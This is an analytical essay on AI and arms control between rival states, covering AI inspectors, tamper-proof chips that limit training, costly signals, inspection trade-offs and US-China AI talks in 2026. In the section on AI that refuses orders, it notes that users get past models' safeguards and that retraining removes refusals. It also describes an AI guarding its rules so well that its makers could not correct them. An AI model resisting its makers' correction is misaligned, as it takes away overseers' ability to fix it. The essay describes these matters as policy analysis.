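Whether AI makes that president's decision safer depends on how much people trust it. Suppose a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening once every 20 years, and the officers on duty correctly dismiss 95 per cent of these reports, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. A false alarm would then get past them about once every 400 years. Now suppose an AI system replaces it, and officers trust the new system more because of its better record, so they dismiss only 75 per cent of its false alarms. If it raised false alarms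 as often as the old system, one would get past them about every 80 years. To be as safe as the old system, it would have to raise them no more than once a century.

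## Promises that rivals can check

The governments that promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches gave their rivals no way to check. Most promises between great powers have this weakness, and if AI could fix it, AI might do more for peace than nuclear weapons have. Nuclear weapons make war ruinous, but rivals who have them still arm against each other and doubt each other's promises. In the earlier example of a region that yields 100 a year, the falling state attacked only because nothing could hold the rising state to an equal split. If technology could enforce the split, peace would not depend on each side fearing the other's weapons.

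A checkable promise has to expose cheating while the other side can still respond, or make cheating physically difficult. If the rising state breaks the deal once it is too strong to resist, proof of the breach does not help its rival.

### Inspectors that can forget

Satellites already let states watch each other's silos and shipyards without consent, and AI can study far more images than human analysts can. If a state needs two weeks to bring banned launchers into a base and hide them, a rival that photographs the base monthly will detect this about half the time, and one that photographs it daily will almost always detect it.

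A state needs inspectors to learn what goes on inside a rival's buildings, but a human inspector can't forget what he has seen. Two states might instead use an AI inspector and agree on one question for it to answer, such as whether a building holds more than ten missiles. The AI would examine the building and answer yes or no, and officials from both sides would then destroy the computer it ran on to erase what it had seen.

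Arms inspectors have long done something similar with cruder tools. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. In 2016 physicists at Princeton went further with a neutron test that could show whether two sets of metal cubes matched without recording how either set was arranged.

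Even one-word answers can reveal too much if the inspecting state chooses the questions. It could find one launcher among a million squares with 20 questions, each asking which half of the remaining area holds the launcher. A treaty would have to fix the questions in advance. Each state would also have to trust the inspector, and would worry that the other had hidden an instruction in the inspector's software or had practised fooling a copy of it.

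### Chips that limit their owners

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes a way to build limits into AI hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that could prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders and block work that broke agreed rules. The device would disable itself if anyone tampered with the case. A company could then prove, without revealing what its models were for, that it had not trained one above a certain size.

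To preserve the balance of power, states could cap the size of models or the total number of chips, or require the leader to share its best models. They could also give each other a veto. If every chip needed a licence regularly renewed by both governments, either could stop the other's AI by refusing to renew. Aarne and Petrie see this as similar to MAIM but less violent, since a worried state could switch off a project instead of bombing it. They expect states to use the veto mainly as leverage to make a leader slow down or share.

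Leading states would much prefer a narrower sovereignty guarantee that leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact, because the leaders would keep most of the benefits of being ahead. The guarantee could also protect states without nuclear weapons by ruling out powerful new offensive weapons. But lagging states have good reason to refuse it, because they may be too weak to renegotiate by the time someone invents an unforeseen way to defeat their missiles. Inspectors would also have to watch the leader's entire research system to be sure that nobody is working on such a method.

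Every state would have to trust the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every device contain two processors, one made by each of two rival blocs, and lock itself if they disagree. They also want inspectors to take apart one finished device in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. The chance would be 95 per cent with 3,000 doctored devices, under 10 per cent with 100, and 0.1 per cent with one. Random checks would therefore work well against a state that wanted to train a huge model in secret, which takes many chips, but would hardly hinder a thief who needed a single doctored device to copy a finished model.

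Whether a state would keep such an agreement depends on what it could gain by cheating. Suppose the present balance is worth 100 to each side, winning the race is worth 150, and losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. If the first to cheat has a 75 per cent chance of winning, and a renewed race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 150, or about 101, almost the same as the 100 from keeping the deal. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a fairly small risk of catastrophe could deter both sides from cheating. But a leader who thought winning was worth 300 would cheat unless the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 56 per cent.

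The cheater's head start matters just as much. If its rival could respond quickly and cut the cheater's chance of winning to 60 per cent, cheating would be worth only 81 in the first case. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement under which chips only report their activity may be more stable than one under which chips enforce the rules. If chips enforced the rules, a state that secretly unlocked its own would gain a long lead while other states' chips stayed locked. With reporting alone, the others could abandon the limits as soon as they detected the breach.

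### AI that refuses orders

If armies come to depend on AI, a state could also reassure its rivals by building AI that will not carry out an attack. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. They use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a promise that leaves a state unable to crush its rivals, even if its leaders later want to.

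Nobody can yet give such a guarantee. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their makers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. A rival would also have to be sure that no other model, without these restrictions, existed in a secret data centre. Even a model that refused to plan an attack might help invent a material or sensor that made one possible.

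The rule would also have to survive from one generation of AI to the next, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing on the rule intact, the rule would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. An AI that protected its rules well enough to prevent this loss would be dangerous in another way, because its makers could not correct a mistake in them.

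Simpler built-in limits on weapons look more practical. An active shield is a weapon that works only for defence, for example by firing only after an enemy attacks. But its owner could trick it into detecting an attack that had not happened, and an enemy could try to hide a real one. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only need to detect its own location. The locks that stop American crews from firing nuclear weapons without a code are a partial precedent, although they restrict the crews and not the government.

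### Making restraint believable

A state can also make its promises more credible by attaching a cost to them. Patell and Guest sort these costly signals into four kinds and ask whether each could convince a rival that the United States would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
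| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow published rules | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research for years | The same |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Money or chips that a third party holds | The stake may be too small, or the state may seize it back |

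An aggressive government that values dominance at 100 would spend 30 now to keep its rivals quiet until it could dominate them, so spending 30 proves nothing about its intentions. A penalty of 30 for breaking its word would not deter it either, because it would still come out 70 ahead. Only a penalty of at least 100 would. Advanced AI makes such a penalty harder to set, since a sum that hurts today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown tenfold. Intentions can also change, and a rival that trusts the current president has no assurance about the next one.

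Of the four, reducible costs look the most promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would have to act fast, because the same American forces might try to take them back.

None of these measures would convince a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, but real governments are much less certain. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then try to subjugate China. The combined risk is 7.5 per cent. If they would attack only when the risk exceeded 5 per cent, American reassurance could prevent an attack by lowering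 the last figure from 50 to 30 per cent, which would bring the combined risk down to 4.5 per cent. Modest steps, such as giving Congress more say over a first strike, might achieve that. Patell and Guest warn that a few of these steps could backfire. For example, new rules for weapons designed by AI might make a rival think such weapons were close.

### How an inspection can help an attacker

Rivals seldom limit their weapons, even when both would gain from doing so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole answer, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect it. They argue that states refuse because an inspection open enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an attacker.

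Their model gives a condition for a deal. Suppose one state has promised not to arm. If it cheats, its secret effort succeeds in any given year with probability λ, and if it does not succeed that year, its rival catches it with probability τ. Cheating costs *k* a year. Success would leave the state better off by *G* than if its rival had punished it, and *S* is what the deal saves the two sides together. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal can hold only if

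[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

With λ = 0.1, *S* = 20, *G* = 100 and *k* = 1, the rival has to catch at least 39 per cent of attempts. If satellites catch only 20 per cent, the deal needs inspectors.

But inspectors may also find out where a state keeps its missiles, which would raise its rival's chance of winning a war. In the earlier example of two equal states, a rise from 0.5 to 0.65 was enough to make attacking worth more than an even split. If inspections caused a rise that large, the inspected state would be better off keeping the inspectors out.

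Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weak. The most successful agreement of the period limited battleships and other capital ships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although it had little left to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubts about Iraq's weapons contributed to the 2003 war.

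An AI inspector that answered only yes or no would address this problem, since it could raise τ without telling an attacker where to aim. Satellite monitoring by AI might make the problem worse, because software that can follow every missile truck to check a treaty can also choose targets.

Fast progress in AI creates a separate problem that better detection alone cannot solve. If cheating succeeded within a year with probability 0.3, the right side of the condition would be 29, while the left could not exceed 20 even if inspectors caught every failed attempt. A deal would then need checks weeks apart instead of a year apart.

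### The dead zone

The trade-off is worst for technologies that civilians and soldiers use in similar ways. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how the mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would struggle to check its military use without learning a rival's secrets. A farmer's drone network could, with small changes, scout for an army, and an inspector might have to read its code and training data to tell which use it was for.

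Nuclear power is easier to inspect than AI because it is a small part of the economy. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visits a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI".

Their argument is strongest against limits on what states use AI for. It is weaker against limits on the size of AI projects, because a very large data centre is hard to hide and an inspector can count its chips without reading any code. A cap on size might calm fears that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, but it would do little about drones or cyberattacks that need only a modest model.

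### What inspectors could count

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large objects that satellites can see | Silos, missile submarines in port, bombers | Data centres, power supplies and cooling |
| Smaller objects that inspectors can count on site | Warheads on a missile | Chips in a declared data centre |
| A scarce ingredient | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips, which few factories can make |
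| Knowledge | Warhead designs, which change slowly | Algorithms and trained models, which fit on a disk |
| Use | Test explosions, which others can detect | Computation, which looks the same from outside whatever its purpose |

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which the owner could cover to hide their design. Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz point out that such checks depended on physical measurements that experts from both sides could repeat. There is no comparable measurement of whether an AI system will cause harm.

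Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium in AI. No single country has the whole supply chain for the best ones, so tracking them from the factory is feasible, at least for new chips. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays at about a few kilograms, while the number of chips needed for a given model keeps falling. If a treaty allowed each side a million chips and one side hid another 50,000, the hidden chips would draw about 75 megawatts, which a large factory could mask. If better algorithms made training three times as efficient each year, after three years those chips could do as much as 1.35 million chips could when the treaty began. A cap on chips would therefore have to tighten almost every year, and the two sides would have to agree on each change.

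Many of the methods for checking promises about AI are still ideas.

| Method | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite monitoring | In use for decades, and able to show the size and power supply of data centres |
| On-site inspection with restricted instruments | Proven under nuclear treaties |
| Warhead tests that reveal only a match | Demonstrated in a laboratory on stand-in objects |
| Security modules that vouch for a chip's software | On sale, but with commercial attackers in mind and not hostile states |
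| Chips that enforce international rules | A proposal that its designers thought might need several more years |
| AI that follows published rules | In everyday use, but not reliable enough for a guarantee |
| AI inspectors, active shields and chips held abroad | Ideas on which no arms treaty relies |

### A cartel of AI powers

Vaynman and Volpe think states can't limit AI itself, so they propose keeping military AI distinct from civilian AI. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree that AI in weapons must carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or stay on separate networks. Members would sell military AI only to buyers that adopt the same standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, attaches conditions to nuclear sales.

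Their best precedent comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the superpowers launched satellites and nuclear missiles in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos and left the space rockets above ground, so satellites could tell the two apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts, keep access to rich markets and get help with the costs of compliance.

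The precedent is weaker than it looks, because each superpower hid its missiles for its own protection. An army gains no such protection from watermarking its AI, and a state that wanted to cheat would use an unmarked civilian model. To catch it, other members would have to audit its military systems, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest, which would bring back the trade-off the cartel was meant to avoid. Developers who let anyone download their models could also supply armies outside the cartel.

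Vaynman and Volpe say their plan depends on three conditions: a secret lead must be short and bring only a limited advantage, reaching AGI first must not let a state eliminate its adversaries, and the rules must not force companies to reveal damaging secrets. They also assume that the public will hear about breakthroughs and that the great powers will reach them at about the same time. These conditions describe a fairly calm race. If a state came to believe that a few months' lead could be decisive, it would have a strong reason to leave the cartel just when others most needed it to stay. Even a successful cartel would only preserve the chance to limit weapons later.

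### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons that November. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The two governments started again in September 2026, holding what China's commerce ministry called a first dialogue on AI during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Treasury Secretary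 Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement covers far more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but is just as hard to check, because a drone looks the same whether a person or its software picked the target.

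The two governments also disagree about how far to go. Trump told the leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). New American curbs on AI chips were already straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The curbs make a treaty on chips harder, since China would be agreeing to let the United States count the chips it is trying to keep China from getting.

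A warning channel could still prevent a misunderstanding, and the United States and the Soviet Union also started with that modest step. They set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles and 24 years before one that let inspectors into each other's missile bases. AI is moving too fast for a similar timetable. There is perhaps a 15 per cent chance that by 2035 the United States and China will have an agreement that lets each check the other's largest data centres, and less than a 5 per cent chance that chips will enforce it.
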